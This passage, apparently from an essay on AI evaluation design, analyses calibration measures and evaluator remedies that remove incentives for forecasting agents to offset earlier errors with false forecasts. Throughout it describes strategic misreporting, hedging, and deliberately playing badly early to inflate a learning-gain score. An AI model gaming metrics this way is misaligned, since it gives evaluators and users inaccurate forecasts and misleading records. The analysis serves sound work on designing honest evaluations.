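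To be proof against offsetting, a calibration measure must be truthful (honesty has the lowest expected penalty), complete (the penalty for accurate forecasts goes to zero) and sound (the penalty for inaccurate forecasts does not). Any two of these properties are easy to achieve together. A score that is always zero is truthful and complete, the Brier score is truthful and sound, and expected calibration error (ECE) is complete and sound.

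The Brier score isn't complete, because even perfect forecasts of a fair coin receive a penalty of 0.25 per toss. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) trace such a penalty to the part of the score that depends on separating likely events from unlikely ones, which nobody can do with tosses of a fair coin.

It would be convenient to subtract the unavoidable penalty, p(1 − p), but only the forecaster knows p. If the evaluator uses the stated probability x instead and subtracts x(1 − x), the expected score becomes

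(p − x)(1 − 2x)

A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely then expects a score of zero for reporting 80% and −0.045 for reporting 65%. Lower scores are better, so the corrected score rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* gives an example of why truthfulness and calibration pull in different directions. Suppose that events alternate between "no" and "yes", and compare three ways of forecasting them:

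| Forecasts for "no" and "yes" events | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score improves steadily as the forecasts move towards the outcomes, as a truthful score of a single forecast must. Calibration gets worse before it gets better, because none of the events given a 25% chance happen and all of the events given a 75% chance do.

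### Counting a random half of the forecasts

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the subsampled smooth calibration error in 2024. It builds on smooth calibration error, which pools forecasts with nearby values. The evaluator calculates the smooth calibration error of every subset of the forecasts and averages the results.

This is the same as tossing a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, then averaging over every way the coins could land. The evaluator never draws a subset, so the measure adds no randomness. Twenty forecasts have about a million subsets, so for a long record an evaluator might approximate the average from a large sample of them.

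A false forecast can cancel an earlier error only in subsets that contain both. In a subset that contains the false forecast but not the earlier error, the forecast is a new error.

Squared bias shows the effect in numbers. Suppose each forecast counts with probability q. Averaged over all subsets, the squared bias is

q² × A² + q(1 − q) × (total Brier score)

where A is the accumulated imbalance at the end. On the last forecast, a forecaster who believes p and already has an imbalance of A does best to report p − qA, instead of the p − A that is best when every forecast counts. With p = 0.8 and A = 0.3, the best reports are:

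| Chance that each forecast counts | Best last report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 77% |

Subsampling therefore shrinks the misreport without removing it. The formula also limits how much any strategy can gain over a whole sequence. Let V be the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events. An honest forecaster of independent events expects both A² and the total Brier score to equal V, so the expected honest penalty is qV. A strategic forecaster may be able to bring A² close to zero, but no forecaster can get an expected total Brier score below V. The expected penalty is therefore at least q(1 − q)V, so strategy can reduce the honest penalty by at most a fraction q.

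Suppose each of the ten days has an 80% chance of rain. When every forecast counted, correcting the full imbalance each day cut the expected squared bias from 1.6 to 0.16. When only half the forecasts count, that strategy and honest forecasting both give an expected squared bias of 0.8, because the extra Brier loss exactly cancels the gain. A forecaster who corrects a small part of the imbalance each day, and more towards the end, can reduce it to about 0.52.

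Subsampling works because it mixes the Brier term, which favours honesty, into a score that rewards cancellation. The smaller q is, the more the Brier term dominates.

The same thing happens in the example with 100 fair coins, 100 impossible events and 100 certain ones. A forecaster could bring the smooth calibration error to zero by saying 50% for some events whose outcomes it knew. The figures are expected totals over the 300 events.

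| Strategy | Smooth calibration error | Subsampled version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | about 4 | about 2.8 |
| Repairs each coin at once, with 100 false forecasts | 0 | about 2.8 |
| Waits until all coins have landed, with about 8 false forecasts | 0 | about 2.1 |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest penalty is never more than a constant multiple of the best achievable one, with the same constant for all sequences, including those in which events depend on each other. Their proof compares both penalties with a measure of how unpredictable the sequence is, which is roughly the square root of V for independent events with plenty of uncertainty. The honest penalty is at most a fixed multiple of this measure, and no other forecasting strategy can bring the penalty below a fixed fraction of it.

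A guarantee of this kind rules out the enormous gains from dishonest forecasting that other calibration measures allow, but the last row of the table shows that it doesn't make honest forecasting the best strategy. An agent trained hard on the subsampled measure could still learn to wait and then make a few dishonest forecasts.

Forecasters who know nothing about the events can also use the measure. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster can keep the total penalty to the order of √T on any sequence of T events without randomising, even if an opponent chooses the sequence. Qiao and Valiant construct an opponent that makes that rate impossible for ECE.

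### Forecasts that people act on

A traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% might have done better to take it every day, or never. The traveller's regret is how much better the better of those two choices would have been. U-calibration error is the largest regret that any such user of the forecasts could have had, so a low value means that every user's regret is low.

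Qiao and Zhao looked for a truthful measure that also gives this guarantee. They found that subsampling U-calibration error removes the gain from offsetting earlier errors but leaves two other incentives to make false forecasts.

A forecaster can reduce its expected penalty by hedging. Suppose that 500 events each have a 20% chance of happening and 500 others each have an 80% chance. An honest forecaster reports these chances. About half the time, more than 100 of the events at 20% will happen, typically about seven more. A user who acts only on forecasts above, say, 20.1% will then usually regret having ignored those events. A strategic forecaster reports 40% and 60% instead. Users would regret ignoring the events at 40% only if more than 200 of the 500 happened, which is about eleven standard deviations above the expected number. The forecasts of 60% have the same margin, so the expected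 penalty is practically zero.

The false forecasts still hurt people. A traveller who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 30% now carries it every day, although on half of the days the chance of rain is only 20%. U-calibration error misses this harm because it compares the traveller only with someone who does the same thing every day. Subsampling makes no difference, since a random half of the forecasts has the same wide margin. This hedge is a fixed distortion rather than an offsetting error, because the forecaster chooses it before seeing any outcome.

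The other motive is that users switch decisions at a sharp threshold. Suppose a forecaster says 49% for 500 events that all happen and 51% for 500 that don't. A user who acts only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong all 1,000 times. If the forecaster had said 50% throughout, the record would have been perfectly calibrated, so a tiny change in the forecasts moves the U-calibration error from zero to a very large number.

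Qiao and Zhao describe an opponent who exploits this jump to penalize honest forecasters. The opponent starts with a range from 49% to 51% and gives the first event the middle probability, 50%. If the event happens, the opponent keeps the upper half of the range, so the next probability is 50.5%. If that second event doesn't happen, the opponent keeps the lower half of what remains, and the next probability is 50.25%. However the events turn out, those that happened all had probabilities below the final range, and the rest had probabilities above it. A user who follows an honest forecaster and whose threshold lies in the final range is therefore wrong every time. A forecaster who ignores the small differences and always says 50% gets a far lower penalty, of the order of √T, if the original range is narrow enough for the length of the sequence.

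They generalise this into a conflict between three goals. A measure that gives calibrated forecasts low penalties and limits every user's regret must penalise honest forecasters heavily on some sequences where a strategic forecaster does well. Subsampled smooth calibration error avoids this conflict because it does not limit every user's regret. On the record with 49% and 51%, the smooth calibration error totals 5.1, less than luck alone typically produces in 1,000 coin tosses, even though users with a threshold of 50% were wrong every time.

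The opponent needs probabilities of unlimited precision, since after twenty events the range is a million times narrower than at the start. Qiao and Zhao therefore also consider a world in which each probability includes some random variation, as it might when forecasters rely on changing side information. For this setting they propose step calibration error:

step calibration error = largest value over α of |Σ (outcome − forecast), over forecasts of α or less|

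The evaluator tries every threshold α, adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below it, and keeps the total with the largest absolute value. On the record with 49% and 51%, a threshold of 49% gives a total of 255. The measure also penalises hedging. When the forecaster says 40% for 500 events that each have a 20% chance, about 100 fewer happen than the forecasts imply, so the error is about 100. An honest forecaster's error would usually be below 25.

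The subsampled version averages this error over all subsets, as before. It is always at least half of the ordinary step calibration error, so it still limits users' regret. When events are independent, an honest forecaster's penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable penalty. If the events depend on each other but random variation spreads each probability over a range of width c, the multiple is of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows slowly with the length of the record. The guarantee is therefore weaker when there is less variation.

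### Forecasts submitted all at once

The guarantees described so far are approximate, but exact truthfulness is possible in the batch setting, where forecasters make all their forecasts before seeing any outcome. They can't respond to a miss in this setting, but older calibration measures still reward them for forecasts they don't believe.

ECE penalises an honest forecaster who states many different probabilities, because each forecast forms its own group. If 100 independent events have probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.48, while a forecaster who says 50% for everything has an ECE of about 0.04. A forecaster who says 51% for everything, which is slightly too high, also scores much better than the honest forecaster.

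Other calibration measures share ECE's problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, by Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu, shows that replacing all the forecasts in a record with their average never raises the error under any earlier calibration measure it considers, whatever the outcomes. In many records, the replacement lowers the error.

Hartline, Hu and Wu propose the averaged two-bin calibration error. The evaluator picks a boundary b between 0 and 1 and puts the forecasts below b in one bin and the rest in another. Within each bin, the evaluator adds up forecast minus outcome and squares the total. The error is the average over all positions of the boundary:

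error = average over b of [(Σ errors below b)² + (Σ errors at or above b)²] ÷ T²

A single bin would not be enough. Suppose a forecaster says 30% for 500 events with a 70% chance and 70% for 500 events with a 30% chance. The errors cancel in one bin, although the forecasts are reversed. With two bins, the boundary falls between 30% and 70% in 40% of positions, and each bin then has an error of about 200 events. Averaged over all positions, the measure is 0.032, whereas an honest forecaster of the same events would expect about 0.0002.

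The proof of truthfulness rests on the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. For any bin whose contents are fixed, the expected squared total is

(Σ forecasts − Σ true probabilities)² + Σ p(1 − p)

An honest forecaster makes the squared difference zero in every bin, which leaves only the noise in the outcomes. The total noise across both bins always equals the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events, however the forecaster divides them between the bins. Regrouping the events therefore can't reduce the noise, and no set of forecasts can have a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

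This argument fails for the usual squared version of binned ECE, which divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin. With 100 fair coins, an honest forecaster expects an error of 0.0025 if all the coins share one bin and 0.25 if each has its own. A forecaster can therefore greatly lower its expected error by stating similar values so that events share a bin. Dividing every bin's squared total by the same number removes that gain. Evaluators can also keep the usual version if they sort the forecasts and put an equal number in each bin, which makes the divisors equal.

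On the 100 events with chances between 1/3 and 2/3, honest forecasting does slightly better than always saying 50%, as measured by the averaged two-bin error. If the evaluator draws the events at random after the forecasters have chosen their methods, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.00241 and the constant forecaster's is 0.0025. A forecaster who already knows all 100 probabilities can match the honest forecaster by stating their exact average every time, but no forecaster can achieve a lower expected error.

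The measure is exactly truthful only when the events are independent. Suppose a questionnaire asks twice, in different wordings, whether a team will win, and the forecaster believes the chance is 50%. If the forecaster honestly answers 50% both times, the two errors never cancel, because the outcomes are always equal, and the expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead answers 40% to one question and 60% to the other, the boundary sometimes falls between the two forecasts, and the expected error drops to 0.226. An evaluator should therefore remove duplicate questions, and be careful with closely related ones, before relying on the proof.

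It also fails when forecasters see earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. If a fair coin flip is followed by an event that is certain to happen, honest forecasts of 50% and 100% give an error of 0.0625 whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the batch setting, no other pair of forecasts has a lower expected error.

In the sequential setting, the forecaster can see the result of the toss before it forecasts the certain event. It gives that event 100% after heads and 50% after tails. After tails, both forecasts are in the same bin wherever the boundary falls, and their errors of +0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero. This halves the expected error to 0.031. The variances are no longer enough to answer the question, because the forecaster makes the false forecast only when it has an earlier error to cancel.

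### Why no sequential measure can be exactly truthful

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* left open whether a different measure could do better in the sequential setting. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure can. For any such measure, and for all sufficiently long records, there is some sequence on which a false forecast lowers the expected penalty, even when the events are independent.

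Their simplest illustration uses a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose ten fair coins come first and ten certain events follow. The forecaster says 50% for each coin. About one time in 1,000, all ten coins land on 0, which counts as the event not happening. If the forecaster then honestly says 100% for the certain events, the record has ten forecasts of 50% for events that didn't happen. If it keeps saying 50%, the record has twenty forecasts of 50%, and exactly half of those events happened.

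With enough coin flips and events whose outcomes are certain, a complete and sound measure must give a lower penalty to the record that looks calibrated than to the honest one. A forecaster can therefore lie after one rare history of outcomes and tell the truth in every other case. This lowers the penalty when that history occurs and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so complete honesty is not the best strategy.

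A measure might treat early and late forecasts differently, which would spoil this particular example. The general proof handles such measures by comparing two ways of producing a record:

- In the calibrated record, every forecast is 50% and a fair coin decides each outcome.
- In the miscalibrated record, a fair coin again decides each outcome, but the forecast is 50% when the outcome is 0 and 100% when it is 1. Events at 50% therefore never happen.

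Once the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the calibrated record a lower expected penalty than the miscalibrated one. We can turn the calibrated record into the miscalibrated one by changing a single position at a time, so at least one of these changes must raise the expected penalty. The only difference at that position is that an event that happened now has a forecast of 100% instead of 50%.

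After some history, the measure must therefore give a lower expected penalty for forecasting 50% on a certain event than for forecasting 100%. Gokul and colleagues build a sequence around that history. The sequence has a fair coin wherever the history has a forecast of 50% and a certain event wherever it has a forecast of 100%, followed by one more certain event and then only fair coins. The forecaster gives the true probability each time, except that it says 50% for the extra certain event if every earlier coin has landed on 0.

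The theorem guarantees only a tiny gain. For T forecasts of fair coin flips, the gain is at least 2^(2 − T) ÷ T times the difference in expected penalty between the calibrated and miscalibrated records. For 20 forecasts, that is about one five-millionth of the difference. This minimum applies to every complete and sound measure, but some measures, such as ECE, allow far larger gains.

Gokul and colleagues also asked whether weaker requirements would avoid the conflict. They considered measures that must be complete and sound only for forecasters who give the same forecast every time, as in the definitions by Haghtalab and colleagues, but must be truthful even when events depend on each other. Under any such measure, someone who forecasts 50% for independent events with a 75% chance has an expected penalty at most three times that of an honest forecaster. If the honest penalty shrinks to zero,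 the penalty for the false forecast must too. The Brier score stays within this limit because both penalties are substantial, at 0.1875 for the honest forecast and 0.25 for the false one.

Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts, *No perfectly truthful sequential calibration measure* and *Characterizing perfect truthfulness in continuous online calibration*. According to Gokul and colleagues, Dewasurendra's proofs require honesty to be best for every sequence, including those with dependent events, while their own main theorem requires it only for independent events. Their theorem is stronger on this point because it assumes less. Dewasurendra's versions of completeness and soundness are closer to those of Haghtalab and colleagues, which require less of the measure, so his results most resemble the version with the factor of three.

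### Making the remaining gain very small

The rare histories in the proof suggest a way to limit the damage. If honest forecasters seldom have a calibration error larger than some threshold, an evaluator can ignore errors below it, and forecasters will seldom have anything to repair. Gokul and colleagues turn this into a general recipe. Applied to smooth calibration error, averaged over the T forecasts, it gives

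penalty = max(0, smooth calibration error − T^(−α)) + T^(−α) × average Brier score

The evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1/2. The threshold T^(−α) shrinks as the record's length T grows, but more slowly than the errors caused by luck, which shrink like 1/√T.

The threshold alone would remove almost all of the gain from lying, but a forecaster whose calibration error is below it would have no reason to tell the truth, so the small Brier term provides one. The term's weight shrinks along with the threshold, so the penalty for accurate forecasts approaches zero and the measure remains complete. The measure also remains sound, because a lasting calibration error will eventually exceed the threshold.

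With α = 1/4, the threshold for the 300 coins and known events is 0.24. The penalties are then:

| Strategy | Smooth calibration error per forecast | Average Brier score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | about 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| Waits until all coins have landed | 0 | about 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Repairs each coin at once | 0 | 0.167 | 0.040 |

Honest forecasting now scores strictly better than offsetting. Even if all 100 coins landed heads, the honest forecaster's calibration error would be only 0.167, below the threshold, so offsetting it would bring no benefit and would worsen the Brier score.

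On other sequences, extreme luck can push an honest forecaster over the threshold, and a false forecast may then reduce the penalty. The recipe's clearest numerical results are for Laplace-kernel calibration error, which pools nearby forecasts much as smooth calibration error does. With α = 1/4 and 1,000 forecasts, Gokul and colleagues' bounds imply that the penalty for honest forecasting is at most 7% above the lowest achievable. With 10,000 forecasts, the excess is at most about one part in 70 million. These bounds hold even when events depend on each other. As the number of forecasts grows, the possible gain from false forecasts falls almost as fast as the impossibility theorem allows.

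This is a much stronger guarantee than the unspecified constant for subsampled smooth calibration error, but the threshold can hide real mistakes as well as chance errors. With 10,000 forecasts and α = 1/4, the threshold is 0.1. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen 52% of the time has an error of 0.08, which is below the threshold, and the Brier term adds only 0.0006 to the penalty. Raising α to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 0.025 and catch this error, but the same bound would then allow an honest forecaster's penalty to be more than 50 times the lowest achievable.

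## What else can an evaluator change, and what signal is lost?

An evaluator can often remove the reward for offsetting errors without adopting a new calibration measure. It can rank agents by a different score, limit what they see or remember, count only some of their answers, or publish more than one number. With each option, the evaluator loses some information or leaves agents another reason to misreport.

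### Rank by a proper score and keep calibration as a diagnostic

Suppose the evaluator ranks agents by their average Brier score and publishes their calibration without letting it affect the ranking. An agent that wants the best expected score then has no reason to repair its record. The evaluator can still study calibration by splitting the score into the same calibration, refinement and outcome terms that can help to reveal a repaired record. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls them reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

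Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is zero for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and resolution is high when forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, and this is also the Brier score of someone who forecasts f every time.

Suppose two forecasters predict the same 200 events, half of which happen. The cautious forecaster says 30% for 100 events, of which 30 happen, and 70% for the rest, of which 70 happen. The bold one says 0% for 100 events, of which 21 happen, and 100% for the rest, of which 79 happen.

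| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Bold | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.250 | 0.210 |

The two sets of forecasts tie in the ranking but have different uses. A reader can take the cautious forecasts at face value. The bold ones are badly overconfident but contain more information, and a reader who treated 0% as 21% and 100% as 79% would get a Brier score of 0.166. An evaluator who publishes only the total hides this difference.

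The total also depends on which events are being forecast. If only 5% of them happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without any ability to tell which ones will happen. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between agents that answered different questions.

Siegert warns that estimates of reliability from small samples tend to be too high, because observed frequencies differ by chance from even the best forecasts. In one simulation, a forecaster gave the true probability except when it was 55%, which the forecaster reported as 100%. The true reliability term was 0.034, but estimates from 250 forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.012. A correction can subtract the expected effect of chance, though it sometimes produces a negative reliability term. Small differences in these diagnostics may therefore be due to chance.

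Evaluators who prefer another proper score can divide it in the same way, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) asked 300 novices for the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. Their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in the final phase, but the researchers also measured reliability and resolution separately. One group had practised with an AI that stated cautious probabilities. That group's reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while its resolution rose by 0.010, not clearly more than in the groups that saw the AI's answers in other forms. The cautious AI had mainly taught people to state less extreme probabilities, which the Brier score alone could not have distinguished from an improved ability to recognise cancer cells.

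This remedy doesn't help with entrants who care only about finishing first, since they may still gain by exaggerating unless the organisers award the prize by lottery. It also fails if readers choose agents by the calibration figure anyway.

### Hide outcomes and running scores until the end

Haghtalab and colleagues define a forecaster as a rule that turns the outcomes so far into the next forecast. If outcomes arrive only at the end, the rule can produce only one list of forecasts, however the events turn out. In their three-event example, the forecaster could no longer use the coin's result to choose between misstating the impossible event and misstating the certain one, and the wrong choice would double the imbalance.

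Even if an evaluator hides the score, an agent can work out its record from the outcomes or the news. The safest course is to use questions that resolve only after the agent has made its last forecast.

An agent can still distort its answers without seeing outcomes. If it is judged by expected calibration error (ECE), it can give the same forecast for everything. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* shows that this is a good strategy under older measures even when nobody sees an outcome. An agent facing a pass mark can also estimate its record from its own confidence. If it was 50% sure of each of its first ten answers, it expects to have about five right, and it may gamble on the next question if five is too few.

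An agent cannot learn from results it doesn't see, which is the main drawback of hiding them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) argues that a test of cumulative improvement needs a sequence of attempts under controlled feedback. It sets agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. In one version, the agent gets a single submission per level, while in the other, an agent that fails gets a diagnosis and a second try. Across 17 systems, the second version raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the extra try, so measuring the effect of the feedback would require a third version with a second try but no diagnosis.

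Withholding outcomes may lose less signal in a calibration test for people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier experiments in which showing people the outcome after each judgement did not improve their calibration.

An evaluator can keep some feedback by dividing the test into blocks, showing the agent its outcomes only at the end of each block, and averaging the block scores. The agent can then use what it has learned in the next block, but it can no longer change the score of the block it has finished. However, luck has a larger effect on the scores of small blocks. An honest forecaster of 400 fair coin tosses has an ECE of about 0.02 if all the tosses are scored together. If the same forecasts are scored in ten blocks of 40, the average ECE is about 0.06.

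### Start each item in a fresh context

An AI model's context is the text it can use when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has opened. If the evaluator starts a new conversation for every item and clears the agent's files and stored memories, the agent's context has no record of earlier errors for it to respond to, but the agent also can't use what it learned from earlier items.

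Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, measured how much difference this makes. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. The learning gain was the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three.

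| Model | What it kept between attempts | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Everything | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Everything | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 36.6 | −5.1 |

An evaluator who tested only fresh copies would have missed nearly all of Kimi K3's improvement and underestimated its average score by 16 points. Claude Opus 5's learning gain of −5.1 shows that this measure is rough, since a model that remembers nothing should improve or get worse only through luck or changes in difficulty.

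The evaluator could try giving the agent lessons from past attempts without the results. Li and colleagues tested several methods that turn past attempts into advice. With Kimi K3, a method that writes short reflections after each attempt kept most of the learning gain (+14.8), but one that stores reusable workflows kept only +4.8. Summaries can also mislead. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, the advice from one method ruled out many other combinations for Claude Opus 5, including one that would have worked. These methods were not designed to hide the record, and a lesson such as "my 80% forecasts come true too seldom" would reveal it.

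Fresh contexts don't remove habits that a model learned in training, such as giving up on hard questions. They also don't prevent offsetting within a single long item, such as a game with many levels, if errors can cancel in that item's score. An evaluator who wants to measure both honesty and learning can run the test with and without memory, at about twice the cost.

### Score one item drawn at random

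Experimental economists often ask people to make many decisions and then pay them for one chosen at random, because paying for every decision lets one insure another. Healy's *The Theory of Incentive Compatible Experiments* gives the example of a player who earns $1 for matching an opponent's hidden choice of left or right, and another $1 for correctly guessing that choice.

Suppose the player thinks "left" is 60% likely. An honest player answers "left" both times, which pays $2 with a 60% chance and otherwise nothing. If the player instead plays "left" but guesses "right", exactly one answer is correct, so the player gets $1 for sure. A cautious person may prefer the false guess. If the experimenter pays for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, the honest guess gives a 60% chance of $1 and the false guess only 50%.

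In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) explain when paying for one randomly drawn decision makes honesty the best plan. They assume monotonicity, which means that a person prefers one plan to another if it pays at least as well whichever decision is drawn, and better for at least one. If the experimenter draws decision 7, the person receives whatever they chose in decision 7. A false answer to decision 7 makes that outcome worse and leaves the others unchanged, so the person prefers the honest plan. They prove that if monotonicity is the only assumption about preferences, this is essentially the only payment scheme that makes honesty best.

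Paying for every decision works under a different condition, called "no complementarities at the top", which requires that the best choices in each separate decision also make up the best bundle. Metrics that reward offsetting errors break this condition, because the value of one answer depends on the others.

#### When the draw fails

Some people may treat the whole experiment as a single gamble. In another of Healy's examples, a person prefers a 50% chance of $3 to a sure $1, but prefers a sure $2 to that gamble. If the experimenter randomly picks one of the two questions to pay out, honest answers leave a 25% chance of getting nothing. Someone who particularly dislikes getting nothing might choose the sure $1 in the first question to remove that chance, but an agent that maximises its expected score would not.

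The draw also fails if one answer determines which question comes next. Suppose an experimenter asks for a person's favourite of a, b and c, and then for their favourite of the remaining two. Someone who likes a best and b second gets an equal chance of a or b by answering honestly. Naming b first and a second gives the same chances, and is better if the experimenter is more likely to draw the second question. Similarly, an agent may choose a worse action early because it reveals something useful for later. In a game with many turns, each turn affects the next, so the evaluator should draw a whole game rather than a single turn.

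Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Empirical Tests of Incentive Compatibility*, Healy describes a study in which he and Brown showed people 20 choices between a safe and a risky option. When the choices appeared together in a list, people answered the fourteenth differently depending on whether only that choice counted or the experimenters would draw one of the 20 to count. Healy suspects that they treated the list as one decision about when to switch between the options. *Separated Decisions*, the paper that reports the study, says that people answered honestly when the choices appeared on separate screens in random order.

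Showing questions on separate screens does not always solve the problem. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, showed 1,003 people one question at a time, and random payment still distorted answers to two of the four questions. To detect this, they asked each person one question twice and told some people, before the repeat, that only their second answer would determine their pay. An evaluator could run the same check on an AI agent by telling it that the main test no longer counts and then repeating an earlier question.

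The repeated question should look like any other. Calford and Chakraborty note that in an older experiment, only two of 80 people revised an earlier choice when given the chance after learning that it would count. When the same experiment simply repeated a question, people gave the same answer only 68.4% of the time.

#### What to calculate on the chosen item

Scoring one randomly chosen item prevents errors on different items from cancelling, but under some metrics an agent can still gain by misreporting. If the evaluator calculates the squared bias of a single forecast, the result is its Brier score, so honest reporting is best. If the evaluator calculates ECE, the result is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster who believes 80% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%, regardless of its earlier errors. F1 is undefined if the chosen item is one that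 the agent correctly left unflagged.

If an agent maximises its expected score, grading it on one randomly drawn Brier score gives it the same incentive as grading it on the average of them all, but the average is much less noisy. The random draw is more useful with entrants who become cautious or reckless as their total score changes.

#### How much precision the draw costs

The standard error of an agent's measured accuracy over n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability that it answers each item correctly. The table uses an agent with 80% accuracy on a test of 400 items. The last column gives the chance that an agent with 85% accuracy would rank above it, if the two agents' errors are independent and a coin toss breaks ties.

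| Items that count | Standard error | Chance that the better agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 2 points | about 97% |
| A random 200 | 2.8 points | about 91% |
| One | 40 points | 52.5% |

An evaluator who counts half the items loses little precision, but many pairs of answers can still cancel out, as in the subsampled calibration measures. Counting only one item makes the ranking almost useless.

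The evaluator can avoid most of this loss by using the random draw only to set the reward and still analysing every answer. Economists routinely pay participants for one decision and analyse them all. An evaluator could tell the agent, "One answer, drawn at random, will decide your score. We will study the others, but they will not affect it." The estimate from all 400 answers still has a standard error of 2 points.

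The announcement that one answer counts is honest only if the full results have no consequences for the agent. An evaluator who then uses all 400 answers to rank the agent or decide whether to release it has deceived the agent. Publishing the agent's calibration over all 400 would also give its developer a reason to care about the other answers. The evaluator could instead publish only an average over many agents, but readers would then not learn how well calibrated any one agent is.

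An agent may also recognize that an announcement is false. If the benchmark's public leaderboard reports accuracy over all items, a model that has read about the benchmark can reasonably infer that the whole record counts. Kimi K2.6 often had similar doubts about the note on its score ceiling. In training, the announcement makes little difference if the reward is based on the full record, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward.

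### Report the sequence or several scores

An evaluator can also report more than a single score. In the original example, a reader who sees the ten doubtful events and the fifteen certain ones separately will notice that the forecasts for the two groups are wrong in opposite directions. The evaluator can publish the forecasts and outcomes in order but leave out the questions, so that later models can't memorise the answers.

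Publishing the sequence of results makes an offsetting error easier to notice, but an agent can still benefit from one if most readers look only at the total. Readers also need longer to interpret a sequence than a total.

Separate scores are easier to read. Li and colleagues report each model's best score, average score, learning gain and learning slope, which is the average improvement per attempt. The table shows three of the eleven models they compared in the same agent software, with each model's rank in brackets. The last column, which is not in their results, averages the four ranks.

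| Model | Best score | Average score | Learning gain | Learning slope | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 (1) | 61.0 (1) | 23.0 (3) | 5.22 (4) | 2.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 (2) | 56.1 (2) | 23.8 (2) | 5.88 (2) | 2.00 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 (4) | 51.1 (5) | 25.2 (1) | 6.30 (1) | 2.75 |

GPT-6 Astra is first in the combined ranking but doesn't lead on any of the four scores. A reader who cared only about performance would choose Claude Opus 5.5, and one who cared only about improvement would choose Qwen 3.8 Max.

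Combining scores can also give an agent a new incentive to play badly at the start, because doing so raises its learning gain. In a game with five attempts, losing 20 points in each of the first two raises the gain by 20 and lowers the average score by 8, so the sum of the two scores rises by 12. This shows that a harmless diagnostic can become a bad target, but it is not an offsetting error, because the agent can plan the losses before it has any record.

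Adding a calibration term to the Brier score can reward offsetting errors again. In the example with 25 forecasts, the repair lowers ECE by 0.12 and raises the average Brier score by 0.024. If a reader multiplies ECE by a weight and adds it to the Brier score, the repair improves the combined score whenever that weight is above 0.2. An evaluator who expects readers to combine the scores can check beforehand what a formula rewards and publish it as the recommended one.

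Sometimes it is best not to combine scores. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) tests agents on several benchmarks but compares them only within each one, because the benchmarks use different scales.

| Remedy | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by average Brier score, with calibration as a diagnostic | Repairing calibration to improve the expected score | Exaggerating to finish first, or repairing the record if readers choose by calibration | The reason for a good or bad score, unless the evaluator also publishes its parts |
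| Hide outcomes and scores until the end | Responding to known misses | Fixed distortions, and gambling by an agent that suspects it is behind | Learning from feedback |
| Reveal and score results in separate blocks | Repairing earlier blocks | Fixed distortions within a block | Precision in measuring calibration |
| Start each item in a fresh context | Responding to earlier items | Fixed distortions, and offsetting within a long item | Memory and adaptation |
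| Score one random item | Cancelling errors between items | Fixed distortions, if the score for a single item is not proper | Almost all precision in the ranking, but none in a separate analysis of every item |
| Publish the sequence or several scores | None directly, though repairs are easier to notice | Whatever the readers' own way of combining scores rewards | A single agreed ranking |
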